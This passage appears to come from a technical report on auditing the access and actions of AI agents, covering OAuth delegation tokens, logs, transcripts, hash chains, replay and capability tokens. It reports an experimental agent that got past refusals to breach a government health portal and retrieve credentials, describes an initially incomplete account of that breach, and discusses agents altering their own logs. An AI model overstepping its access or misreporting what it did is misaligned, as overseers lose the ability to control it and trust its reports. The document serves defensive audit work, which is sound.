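AWS itself marks requests that come through the tool servers it manages, attaching one key that shows the request came through such a server and another that names the server. Callers can't forge these keys, but the keys identify the tool server rather than the agent, and they are absent if the agent contacts AWS directly by running a shell command. Customers can have CloudTrail add chosen keys of this general kind to its entries, but according to AWS's *Enrich CloudTrail events by adding resource tag keys and IAM global condition*,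 a key may be missing because it was irrelevant to the policy decision. A missing key therefore doesn't show that a person made the request.

### Impersonation, delegation and token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, provides a way to name both an agent and the person it acts for, which none of the labels so far was designed to do. OAuth is a widely used framework for giving programs access to a service without giving them the user's password. An authorization server issues tokens, which the program presents to the service. RFC 8693 adds a way to exchange one token for another.

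Suppose the company puts a small customer-records service in front of the customers table, and Dana asks the billing agent to correct an address. The exchange could go as follows:

1. Dana signs in, and the agent receives a token that represents her.
2. The agent sends this token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`. It may also send a token that represents itself, as the `actor_token`.
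3. The server checks the tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token for the customer-records service.
4. The agent presents the new token with its request to change the address.

What the auditor can learn depends on the new token. In impersonation, the token identifies only Dana. Jones and colleagues write that a principal impersonating another "is indistinguishable from B in that context", where B is the principal it impersonates. The service believes it is dealing with Dana, and its log will record her name. In delegation, the agent keeps an identity of its own, and the token names both parties. Leaving out the issuer and the expiry time, the main part of a delegation token might look like this:

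```json
{
  "aud": "customer-records",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "scope": "customers.write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-agent"
  }
}
```

`aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `scope` is what the token allows. The first `sub` (subject) is Dana, and the `act` (actor) claim identifies the billing agent as the party acting for her.

If the billing agent was itself working for the ticket agent, a second `act` claim inside the first can name the ticket agent. The outermost claim always identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest. The standard forbids services to use the earlier actors when they decide whether to allow a request, and calls them "informational only". They are still useful to an auditor, though a mistake in them could go unnoticed for a long time because no access decision depends on them. (Chains in which each token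 is narrower than the last come up in the section on grants that a machine can read.)

A related claim, `may_act`, identifies a party that is allowed to act for the subject. If Dana's own token lists the billing agent in `may_act`, that is evidence that the agent was allowed to act for Dana, even if it never exchanged the token.

Delegation tokens don't guarantee that an auditor can tell which agent acted. A request without an `actor_token` can only lead to impersonation, and even with one, the authorization server may issue a token that doesn't name both parties. A service that receives both names may log only the subject, so the auditor again sees only Dana. Every entry in AWS's own log would name the customer-records service's role, because that service now makes every change to the table. Dana and the agent would be named in the customer-records service's log, if anywhere.

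Exchanging the original token doesn't cancel it, so the billing agent still has the token that represents Dana. If another service accepts that token, the agent can appear there as Dana without being identified. Revoking the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, because the standard leaves that to each implementation. The agent's access could therefore outlast the revocation, as with a session under the `export` role.

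The `act` claim is also only as informative as the name inside it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types, or to say what kind of entity an actor is. An auditor who finds `billing-agent` in a token has to know from elsewhere that it refers to a language model and not to an ordinary script. Even a perfect token shows only that Dana had passed some of her rights to the agent, not that she asked for this particular change.

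### The model and the prompt

Even if the company had used every remedy in this section, and the log showed beyond doubt that the billing agent made 28 changes for Dana, the auditor might not know which model and prompt the agent was using at the time. If the company switched the agent to a new model at 02:15, the changes before and after would carry the same role, source identity and `act` claim. The fields that AWS lists for the identity behind a request don't include a model version or a prompt. Without other records, the company couldn't tell whether the faulty changes began with the new model or whether the text of one customer's ticket had caused the old model to make them.

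The company can add some of this itself using AWS session tags, whose values can hold 256 characters, enough for a model's version and a run number. The tag would record the version the launcher requested, so it could be wrong if a supplier updated the model without changing its name.

A prompt is much harder to record in a tag. It rarely fits in 256 characters, and it grows as each tool result is added, while the tags are fixed when the session begins. The most useful tag is probably the run number, provided the company has kept the transcript of that run.

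## What logs and transcripts can prove

If the company did keep the transcript of every run, the auditor has two records of the night, the logs written by AWS and the transcripts written by the software that runs the agents. How much each can prove depends on who wrote it, what it leaves out, how long it was kept and whether an agent could have altered it.

| Record | Who writes it | What it shows | What it usually misses |
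|---|---|---|---|
| Service audit log | The service that received the request | The operation, the principal and the decision | Which agent used a shared account, why, and any kind of event that nobody chose to log |
| Network and host records | Firewalls, routers and operating systems | Which machine or process connected to which address, and when | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Transcript | The software that runs the agent | The instructions, tool calls and tool results | What other programs did after the agent started them |
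| Approval record | The software that asked a person to decide | Who approved or rejected what | Whether the action then happened |

A service's own log is usually the best evidence that something happened, because the service carried out the operation and the agent normally can't edit the entry. Its main weakness is that it may not record every operation. By default, CloudTrail logs administrative operations, such as creating a role or changing a policy. It logs reads of individual files in a bucket, or changes to individual rows in a table, only if the customer turns that on and pays for it. Somebody at the small company must have turned on logging for the tables, since the log contains the 40 changes. If nobody turned it on for the bucket, an agent could have read the deployment key without leaving an entry.

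Network records can partly fill that gap. If the second machine received a few kilobytes from the storage service at 02:40, some program on it may have read a small file. But the record can't show which file, and the release agent reads other files in the bucket every night.

The transcript is the best record of what an agent was trying to do, though it may contain little commentary from the model. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, it found that one model left the commentary empty in more than 75% of its messages. A script that the agent ran appears in the transcript as a single tool call, so an auditor has to look elsewhere to find out what the script did.

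### Whether an approval controlled anything

Many companies require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, and the record of that decision looks like good evidence of what the agent could do next. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such decisions determined the outcome. The researchers ran pairs of trials that started from the same business data and differed only in whether the person approved or rejected the action. They then checked the data itself instead of relying on the agent's description of what it had done.

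Three models were each tested on 100 pairs in a simulated online shop. The models never carried out a rejected action in 300 trials, and they completed the approved action in 293 of 300. In one of the seven failures, the model cancelled one order and then asked again about another action the person had already approved.

The software around the models caused more trouble. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, has to pause while it waits for a decision and then resume. In tests of this step, 336 of 672 approved actions never happened. CrewAI had saved the approval and the business data but had lost the information that the approved step still had to be done. After the researchers repaired the code that schedules the remaining steps, all 672 actions went ahead. With another framework, Agno, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. A different payment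 then used up the reserve, and Agno made the transfer anyway in all four trials.

They also examined publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting online services. Of 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four carried out the protected action after the person had clicked Reject. Three never checked the decision. The fourth followed its rejection branch and then set the status to "Approved". Nobody had tampered with that record, but anyone who relied on it would believe a person had approved the action.

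Deng and colleagues chose cases that were likely to go wrong, and the CrewAI trials repeat only 42 original cases. The figures therefore show that these faults exist in real software, but not how common they are. The lesson for the small company is to check the customer record itself. If Dana rejected a change to account 1182, her rejection is evidence of what she wanted, but the change may still have gone through.

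### Success, refusal and silence

A genuine record of a success shows that the agent could do at least that much, but a refusal proves much less. A write refused at 02:10, for example, shows only that the credential used could not make that write by that route at that time. Another credential might have worked, or the same request might have succeeded an hour later.

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an experimental model internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government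 agency Services Australia. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer".

An auditor with only the health institute's records would have found failed attempts and might have concluded that the agent could not reach non-public government health data, even though the failures were evidence about only one website.

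The absence of any entry is harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor suspects that an event $E$ took place, and that $E$ would have left an entry with probability $c$. If the log contains no false entries, searching it and finding nothing changes the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{no entry})}{P(\neg E \mid \text{no entry})} = (1-c)\,\frac{P(E)}{P(\neg E)}.$$

Suppose $c$ is the probability that the log would have recorded an agent reading the deployment key. If nobody had switched on logging for the bucket, $c$ is zero, and the auditor can't infer anything from the lack of an entry. If $c$ is 0.9, the lack of an entry cuts the odds that an agent read the key to a tenth of what they were. Even with a perfect log, where $c = 1$, the auditor would learn only that no agent read the key. Any of them might still have been able to read it.

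Inaction in a transcript has to be interpreted with the same care. The UK AI Security Institute gave each of the nine models it tested ten attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks. In about 30% of its attempts, one model did little except repeat that it could not comply. The pass rate alone would have made those refusals look like a lack of skill, but the researchers decided they couldn't comment on whether the model could solve the tasks it had not attempted.

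OpenAI's statements about the Medicare portal show how a negative finding can change. In its first email, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found "no evidence" that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Its account had changed by the time it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), eighteen days later. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have meant something different by "credentials" in the email. If not, its first review missed them.

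The claim about patient records has better support, because the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated data and no individual claims or medical histories. If so, the model could not have read patient records there, whatever the logs contain. Somebody still has to find out what else the retrieved credentials gave access to.

### How long the evidence lasts

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June 2026, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that no notification came until 10 September. Those dates are 84 days apart, but they are from different time zones. In Australian Eastern time, the agent gained access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's email arrived just under 83 days later, at 2:42 a.m.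 on 10 September. A one-day difference matters when a system deletes records on a fixed schedule.

Information Age reports the rest of the timeline from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August. Services Australia found the email on 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

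The table applies some common retention periods to an entry made on 19 June. It doesn't describe the portal's own settings.

| Retention period | Where it applies | Entry expires | Available when the email arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Google Cloud's default store for most logs | 19 July | No |
| 90 days | CloudTrail's event history, for administrative operations | 17 September | Yes, for one more week |
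| 180 days | Microsoft 365's standard audit log | 16 December | Yes |

A log that keeps entries for 30 days would have deleted this one before OpenAI's team wrote up the incident. With a 90-day limit, the log would have deleted it two days after Services Australia confirmed the flaw and two days before the prime minister's office heard about it. To keep the entry longer, somebody would have had to save a copy in the week after the email arrived, when few people knew there was a reason to.

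Organisations normally extend log retention when they notice an incident, but the affected organisation apparently noticed nothing. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. The evidence that revealed the breach came from OpenAI's records of its own runs.

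Searching such records can be expensive. OpenAI said publicly that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it has informed more than 100 organisations. The small company has far less to search and could keep its transcripts for a year at little cost, but they contain customers' messages and need their own protection.

### Records that an agent can alter

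If the agents' software saves each transcript as a file on the agent's own machine, an agent with a shell may be able to edit or delete it. The simplest protection is to send each entry to a separate append-only store as soon as it exists. Programs can add entries to such a store but can't change or remove them. (Falsified transcripts come up again in the section on the July 2026 intrusion.)

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same string. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. Write $e_i$ for the $i$th entry, $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining two texts together. Then

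$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log has three entries:

- $e_1$: the report agent changes customer record 1090, with $h_1 = H(h_0 \,\|\, e_1)$.
- $e_2$: the billing agent changes customer record 1182, with $h_2 = H(h_1 \,\|\, e_2)$.
- $e_3$: the billing agent changes customer record 1207, with $h_3 = H(h_2 \,\|\, e_3)$.

If someone edits $e_2$ to name the ticket agent, the entry no longer matches $h_2$. Replacing $h_2$ as well causes a mismatch at $h_3$, which the software calculated from the old value. To hide the edit, the culprit therefore has to replace every hash from $h_2$ to the end of the log. Even that will fail if the auditor has a copy of $h_3$ that the culprit couldn't reach.

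Without the copy kept elsewhere, someone could delete $e_3$ and leave a valid chain of two entries, and whoever runs the store could rebuild the whole chain after any edit. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explicitly excludes an operator who can rewrite the store from the threats it considers. A company that expects outsiders to trust its logs should therefore give recent hashes to an independent party for safekeeping.

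A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. The n8n workflow that set a rejected request to "Approved" could have written that status to a hash-chained log, and every hash would have been correct. A log can also record the wrong source for outside text if the software relies on the text itself to identify where it came from. Shah and Kathrotia describe an earlier experiment in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to match each tool result to the call that had requested it and ignore any statement of origin in the text.

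### Joining records into one history

Most questions about an incident need several records at once. Suppose the auditor wants to know why account 1182 has a new email address:

1. The audit log contains the change and a request identifier.
2. The transcript of run 317 contains the same identifier, in the result of a tool call.
3. Earlier in that transcript, the agent opened ticket 5531, which asked for the new address.
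4. The ticket system's log shows which customer filed ticket 5531.

Each step depends on two records sharing an identifier. If they don't, the auditor has to match them by time, which is unreliable when several agents are active at the same time.

Joined in this way, the records form a provenance graph. Its points include tickets, tool calls and customer records, and its arrows run from what a step used to what it produced. An auditor can follow the arrows backwards from a bad change to find everything that might have influenced it, or forwards from a malicious ticket to find everything the ticket might have affected. If run 317 had opened 30 tickets before making the change, the graph would link all 30 to the change but couldn't show which of them the model acted on.

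The graph has a gap wherever information moves without leaving a record. Suppose the ticket agent saves a note to the agents' shared memory that the company has approved changes to account 1182, without recording that this claim came from a customer. A week later, the billing agent reads the note and changes the account. Its transcript contains the note but no link to the ticket.

Shah and Kathrotia want the software that runs an agent to write a hash-chained record whenever it moves information between the model's working context, the saved history, long-term memory and the outside world. One example is compaction, in which the software replaces older messages with a summary to save space. In tests they cite, compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. An auditor who reads the full history may therefore find an instruction that was no longer in the model's context when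 it acted.

Each record identifies the inputs and outputs, with labels for their source and how far to trust them. It also shows which approval was active and how many times the agent had already used it. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the record lists the rights the agent passed on, including any the sub-agent never uses, so this is one of the few logs that would capture some unused access.

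A test of the design used 240 multi-step trials. Half were normal, and each of the others had one of six kinds of planted fault, such as a summary that dropped a constraint or an approval that the agent reused after the software had undone a step.

| Records available | Faults detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces in the widely used OpenTelemetry format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
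| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the links between inputs and outputs reduced the share of faulty steps identified from 98.3% to 48.3%. The records averaged 524 bytes each. Excluding the full texts, the records for a run with a thousand transfers would take up about half a megabyte, which is too little to justify leaving them out.

The 98.3% probably overstates how well the design works, because the researchers planted their faults at the same transfers that their records cover. The low scores for the other formats are more informative. A log of tool calls cannot show that a summary dropped a constraint. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that live systems need broader testing and that an agent could still act through a channel nobody logs.

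### Running the night again

An auditor can use joined records to explain what happened. To test what else the agent could have done, the auditor can recreate the situation in a copy of the system. For the small company, that means restoring the disks, tables, bucket and policies as they were at 02:30, with a dummy in place of the live site so that the test can't repeat the damage.

The auditor can first carry out the suspected steps without the model, by reading the bucket, taking the key and starting a build job. If the dummy site changes, the route existed. Deng and colleagues did something similar when a model failed to complete an approved action. They ran the action on an isolated copy of the data as it stood at that point, which showed that the action had been possible but the model had not taken it.

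Running the agent itself tests whether it would find the route. One success in a faithful copy is enough to show that the agent could do it, while repeated failure is weaker evidence that it couldn't. Deng and colleagues saw no rejected action go ahead in 100 trials of each model, but their 95% interval for the true rate reaches 3.7%. The same interval would apply if the ticket agent left the key alone in 100 replays. If the agent had a 3.7% chance of taking the key each night, independent of other nights, it would have about a two-in-three chance of taking it at least once in a month.

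Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge. In one set of trials, Deng and colleagues had a model attempt each of 20 selected tasks five times, and it succeeded at three of them on some attempts but not others. The supplier may also have changed or withdrawn the model since the incident. The software around the model also affects results, and Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which changing that software reversed the ranking of models.

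Even an identical model with an exact copy of its instructions may not reproduce a decision. A server running a language model can keep working data from earlier in a session to save time. In another experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the agent's software cancelled part of a session, but the server kept the data from that part. The leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the cancelled text was no longer in the request. Someone who replayed only the request's text on a fresh server could have got a different decision, and the transcript would not have explained why.

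Outside services are even harder to test, because an auditor can seldom copy another company's system. Testing the current system may give the wrong answer if the service has since changed. For example, Railway customers could undo deletions in May but not in April.

### What the law asks companies to keep

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty to keep logs of AI systems. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws can set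 a different period. After a delay, the first of the high-risk duties apply from December 2027.

Six months would have covered the three-month Medicare gap. But an agent that sorts support tickets would probably not count as high-risk, so the small company may have no duty under these articles.

Article 12 covers events, and an unread key in a bucket doesn't produce one. A provider could therefore comply fully without listing what its system could reach. Annex IV, on technical documentation, comes closest to requiring such a list. It calls for a description of how the system interacts, or "can be used to interact", with outside hardware and software. That includes possible connections, but only as part of a general description of the system, so it doesn't require a list of the credentials an agent could reach on a particular night.

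Security standards focus more on identity. NIST Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of controls for US federal systems, requires organisations to identify each user uniquely and to link that identity to "processes acting on behalf of those users". If Dana runs an agent, its actions could then be traced to her, but not necessarily told apart from her own. A separate control covers uniquely identifying services and applications, but each organisation chooses which ones to include. PCI DSS, the standard for businesses that handle payment cards, requires a unique ID for every user and allows shared accounts only as an exception. It also requires businesses to keep audit logs for 12 months.

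Both standards come closer than the AI Act to requiring a record of unused access. NIST's catalogue calls for organisations to specify each account's privileges and review accounts regularly. PCI DSS requires them to review users' access at least every six months. Records of such a review would include permissions that nobody had used.

Neither standard requires a record of everything an agent could have reached at a given moment. The reviews start from accounts, so they can miss a credential such as the deployment key. They also record access as it was on the day of the review, not on the night of the incident.

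## Grants that a machine can read

A company can have a record of the permissions in force that night if it issues each agent a written grant for each job and its services refuse any request that comes without one. These grants are usually capability tokens, the unforgeable references defined in the first section. To find out what an agent was permitted to do at 02:30, the auditor starts with the tokens it had then, including any it didn't use.

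### A token for the ticket agent

Suppose the small company stops letting the ticket agent use the shared account. It puts a ticket service in front of the tickets table, and the service acts only on requests that carry a token. At 02:20 a launcher program, which the agent can't modify, starts a run of the agent and issues this token:

```json
{
  "id": "grant-0412",
  "holder": "ticket-agent, run 402",
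  "on_behalf_of": "support team",
  "permissions": [
    {"object": "tickets", "operation": "read"},
    {"object": "replies", "operation": "write"}
  ],
  "valid_from": "02:20",
  "expires": "02:35"
}
```

| Was the ticket agent permitted to do this at 02:30? | With the shared account | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Yes | Yes |
| Write replies | Yes | Yes |
| Change a customer record | Yes | No |
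| Read the bucket that holds the deployment key | Yes | No |

For the shared account, the auditor had to work out the answers afterwards from several kinds of policy. The launcher wrote its record at 02:20, before the agent did anything, and it covers unused permissions as fully as used ones.

The token lists only direct permissions. If the release agent acts on replies in tickets, the ticket agent could change the live site by writing a reply. So the auditor still has to follow the links between programs, but starts from two permissions instead of five.

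Zagidulin and Caballero found much the same fields in the grant formats they compared: the agent, whoever it acts for, the resource, the actions, any conditions, and the earlier delegations. The formats differ in where they keep these fields. A certificate contains them, so an auditor who finds one in a transcript can read the grant there. An opaque token only refers to a record stored elsewhere, so the auditor needs that record too.

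### How a macaroon works

A token has to resist forgery, and its holder should be able to pass on part of the authority it grants. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that achieves both with HMAC, a hash computed from a message and a secret key. Nobody can feasibly compute the hash without the key, or recover the key from the hash.

The company's ticket service could use it as follows:

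1. The service picks a secret root key $K$ and a random identifier $n$, and computes $s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n)$. The pair $(n, s_0)$ is a macaroon that allows everything the service offers.
2. The service adds a restriction $c_1$, "read tickets or write replies", and computes $s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1)$.
3. It adds $c_2$, "before 02:35", and computes $s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$. The ticket agent receives $(n, c_1, c_2, s_2)$.
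4. The agent wants a helper program to summarise ticket 5531. Without contacting the service, it adds $c_3$, "only read ticket 5531", and computes $s_3 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_2, c_3)$. The helper receives $(n, c_1, c_2, c_3, s_3)$.
5. The helper sends the macaroon with its request. The service finds $K$ from $n$, recomputes the chain and compares the result with $s_3$. It then checks the request against all three restrictions.

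Each string is the key for the next one. If the helper deletes $c_3$ from its macaroon, it needs $s_2$ to match the shorter list, but it can't compute $s_2$ from $s_3$.

Write $P(M)$ for the requests that a macaroon $M$ allows. A request must satisfy every restriction, so adding another restriction $c$ can only shrink the set:

$$P(M + c) = \{\, q \in P(M) : c(q) \text{ holds} \,\} \subseteq P(M).$$

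Attenuation means passing on a grant with narrower rights than one's own. The cryptography in macaroons guarantees that no restriction a holder adds can widen the rights.

A macaroon starts with full access and subtracts from it, so what it permits can change when the service changes. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only store that later gains a delete operation. An old macaroon that doesn't restrict operations would now allow deletion, unless the service refuses deletion by default. An auditor therefore needs to know both the macaroon's text and which operations the service offered on the night in question.

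A macaroon can also require evidence from another service. Suppose the company wants Dana to approve any reply that promises a refund. Whoever adds this restriction picks a new key and encrypts one copy for an approval service, together with the statement it must check, and another copy for the ticket service. If Dana has approved the reply, the approval service uses the key to make a second macaroon, and the agent presents both macaroons. The ticket service can check the second one without contacting the approval service or learning Dana's name. This protects her privacy, but it also prevents the ticket service's log from showing who gave the approval.

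Macaroons take little computation because they use keyed hashes instead of public-key signatures. On a server that Birgisson and colleagues tested, a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA public-key signature took 458. The main drawback for an audit is that only a holder of the root key can check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also create new ones. An outside investigator who finds a macaroon in a transcript has to ask the service whether it is genuine and can't independently verify the answer.

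If the service keeps root keys in a database, it can revoke a macaroon and every copy derived from it by deleting one row. Deleting the key also prevents anyone from verifying old copies, so a company that revokes a macaroon during an incident should first save the key somewhere the live service won't use it.

### Signed chains and OAuth requests

With public-key signatures, the issuer signs a grant with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. UCAN and zCaps, two of the formats that Zagidulin and Caballero evaluated, link these signatures in a chain. The company signs a statement that the ticket agent's key may read tickets and write replies. The agent signs a second statement that the helper's key may read ticket 5531. The helper then signs its request. The service checks every signature and confirms that no step allows more than the one before.

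An auditor with the chain and the public keys can repeat this check months later. Unlike a macaroon, the chain also shows which key passed access to which. Where privacy matters, Zagidulin and Caballero suggest using a new key for each delegation. The company must then keep a separate list of who held each key.

Biscuit, another token format, combines features of the two designs. Any holder can append restrictions offline, as with a macaroon, but anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the token. The restrictions are rules written in a small logic language. The person or program that appends one need not give a name, so an auditor can establish the token's limits but may not learn who held it.

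OAuth, the framework behind the delegation tokens in the section on shared credentials, relies on a server to issue each token. Its standard for rich authorization requests, RFC 9396, lets a program describe the access it wants in a structured form instead of a short label such as `tickets.write`. The ticket agent's request could include:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {"type": "support_desk", "actions": ["read"], "datatypes": ["tickets"]},
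  {"type": "support_desk", "actions": ["write"], "datatypes": ["replies"]}
]
```

Every entry must have a `type`. Each service defines its own types, so an auditor needs the definition of `support_desk` that applied at the time. The server can grant less than the program asked for. It returns the details it granted along with the token, and the auditor should rely on those rather than the request.

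| Format | Who can narrow a token | When the issuer learns of it | Who can check a token later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Any holder, offline | When someone uses the new token, if ever | Holders of the root key |
| Biscuit | Any holder, offline | When someone uses the new token, if ever | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| UCAN and zCaps | Any holder, offline, by signing with its own key | When someone uses the new token, if ever | Anyone with the public keys in the chain |
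| OAuth | The server, through token exchange | Immediately | The server, or anyone with its public key if it signs its tokens |

### Copies that the issuer never sees

The launcher's record for 02:20 shows one token for the ticket agent. If the agent then makes a narrower macaroon for a helper, the record stays the same. The ticket service first receives that macaroon when the helper sends a request. If the helper never sends one, the company may never know that the helper had access.

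This does less damage to the upper bound than one might expect. If $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are all the copies that anybody derived from a token $t$, then

$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} P(t_i) \subseteq P(t).$$

Together, the holders of the copies could directly make only the kinds of request that the original token allowed, but the auditor no longer knows who they were. If the ticket agent had saved its macaroon in the agents' shared notes, the report agent could have used it to write replies until 02:35, even though no record of issue connects the report agent with the ticket service.

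A service can make stray copies of a token useless by accepting the token only from a program that proves it holds a particular private key. Zagidulin and Caballero consider tokens without such a check dangerous at every layer, since tokens tend to turn up in logs and in the text that agents read. They would also keep the private key in a component separate from the agent, because a clever prompt may get the agent to reveal it. The check doesn't stop the ticket agent from making requests on behalf of the report agent and handing over the results. Zagidulin and Caballero advise against a rule that forbids holders to pass access on, because it "only pushes the delegation out of view".

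Copying a token weakens limits on the number of actions more than limits on the kind of action. If a token allows 20 replies and two servers keep separate counts, two copies of the token can produce 40 replies, even though both servers enforce the limit correctly. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a single shared store for the counts. To pass on 5 of its 20 replies, an agent must register the new grant in the store, which deducts 5 from the agent's allowance. If nobody can tell whether an action took effect, the store counts it as used. An auditor could use the store to find every registered holder, but agents could no longer pass on access while offline.

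In Schrock's scheme, each grant also includes a rule for what happens to the grants derived from it when it is revoked. Under `cascade`, the derived grants stop working too, while under `direct` they continue. An auditor who knows that the company revoked the ticket agent's grant at 02:25 also needs to know which rule applied to tell whether the agent's helper still had access at 02:30.

### When the grants give an upper bound

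Write $T$ for all the tokens that an agent had or could have obtained during the period, and $\mathrm{cl}$ for the closure calculation, which follows each effect to the further effects it makes possible. Then the agent's authority $A$ satisfies

$$A \subseteq \mathrm{cl}\Bigl(\,\bigcup_{t \in T} P(t)\Bigr),$$

provided that four conditions hold:

1. **The agent has no other source of access.** If the shared account's secret is still on the ticket agent's disk, the agent can ignore its token and log in as before.
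2. **Every route to the objects checks tokens.** The ticket service may check them perfectly while the database behind it accepts any connection from inside the network.
3. **The company has kept its records of issue.** They must cover tokens from before the period that hadn't yet expired, and the auditor must allow for copies that other agents could have passed on.
4. **Somebody knows what each operation can do.** "Write a reply" is a small permission if a reply is text on a page, and a large one if the support software issues a refund whenever a reply contains a certain code.

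A grant to run shell commands is a good test of these conditions. Suppose the launcher gives the release agent a token to run commands on its machine until 02:35. The grant is genuine, easy to read and on file, but the auditor learns very little from it.

Commands run under a user account, with all the ambient authority of that account and its machine. The first condition therefore fails unless somebody has removed that authority. The second usually fails too, because the program that checks the token checks only the request to run a command, not each file or connection the command then opens. The expiry time is also unreliable, because a command that the agent runs at 02:34 can start a background program that is still working at 03:00. The fourth condition fails because a command can be any program the agent can write, so nobody can list its effects in advance.

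Narrower tools reduce this problem. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a typed call names an operation and its arguments, which a service can check and record before it acts. The company could replace the shell with tools such as "run the tests" and "publish version 12". If the release agent needs a shell, the company could run it in an empty container, as in the section on ambient authority. The container's contents and connections then set the upper bound on what the agent can do, unless it can break out.

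### A kernel with a proof

Developers have mathematically proved a bound of this kind for seL4, a small operating system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the processor and memory. A program on seL4 needs a capability token for each kernel object it uses, such as a region of memory or a channel to another program. The kernel keeps the tokens in its own memory, and programs refer to them by slot number, so a program can't forge a token or paste one into a message as text.

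The developers describe a system in capDL, a capability-distribution language. A capDL file lists the kernel's objects and the tokens each program starts with, and a loader sets up the system from that file. The file gives an auditor a written access matrix before the first program runs.

The integrity proof covers such a distribution of tokens, together with a policy that states which groups of objects each program may change. If the distribution fits the policy at the start, the kernel never lets a program change anything the policy doesn't allow it to change, or collect tokens that would let it do so. A computer has checked the proof down to the kernel's C code. The result holds for any code a program might run, so the auditor doesn't have to judge the agent's skill when assessing what it could do to objects the kernel controls.

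The proof has assumptions of its own:

- The hardware behaves as the proof's model describes.
- The start-up code, some hand-written assembly code and the management of the processor's caches are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are switched off, trusted or restricted by other hardware.
- The policy doesn't allow tokens to pass between programs that it treats as separate.

It also applies only to certain processors and configurations. Integrity concerns changes, while a separate proof covers information flow, except for leaks through timing.

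The seL4 kernel can't control what happens on other computers. Suppose an agent running on it has a network connection and has read the company's deployment key in an email. The agent can send the key to the build service, and seL4 will correctly allow this because the agent is permitted to use the network. The auditor still needs to know which passwords and keys the agent could have read, and what other companies' services would have accepted.

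### Listing everyone who could reach an object

Tokens make it easy to list what one agent could do, but harder to list everyone who could act on one object. After a leak from the customers table, the company will want to know who could have read it. An access control list, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as a list of the principals authorised to have access to an object, provides this information directly. Holders keep their own tokens, so somebody has to search every holder for tokens that refer to the table. A participant in *Do capabilities work?*, a 2015 discussion on a cryptography mailing list, called capability systems worse in this respect because, without a lot of help from the system, nobody can answer "who could have read the file?"

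An access control list is also incomplete, because it leaves out anyone who reaches the object through another program, such as Bob with the forwarder that Alice gave him. But a company that keeps no record of its tokens lacks even an incomplete list.

*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, responds to a closely related claim, that capability systems can't limit how far access spreads. It cites the rule that only connectivity begets connectivity (see the section on permission and authority). Applied to the customers table, the rule gives a cautious answer to the auditor's question: anyone with no chain of tokens leading to the table could not have reached it.

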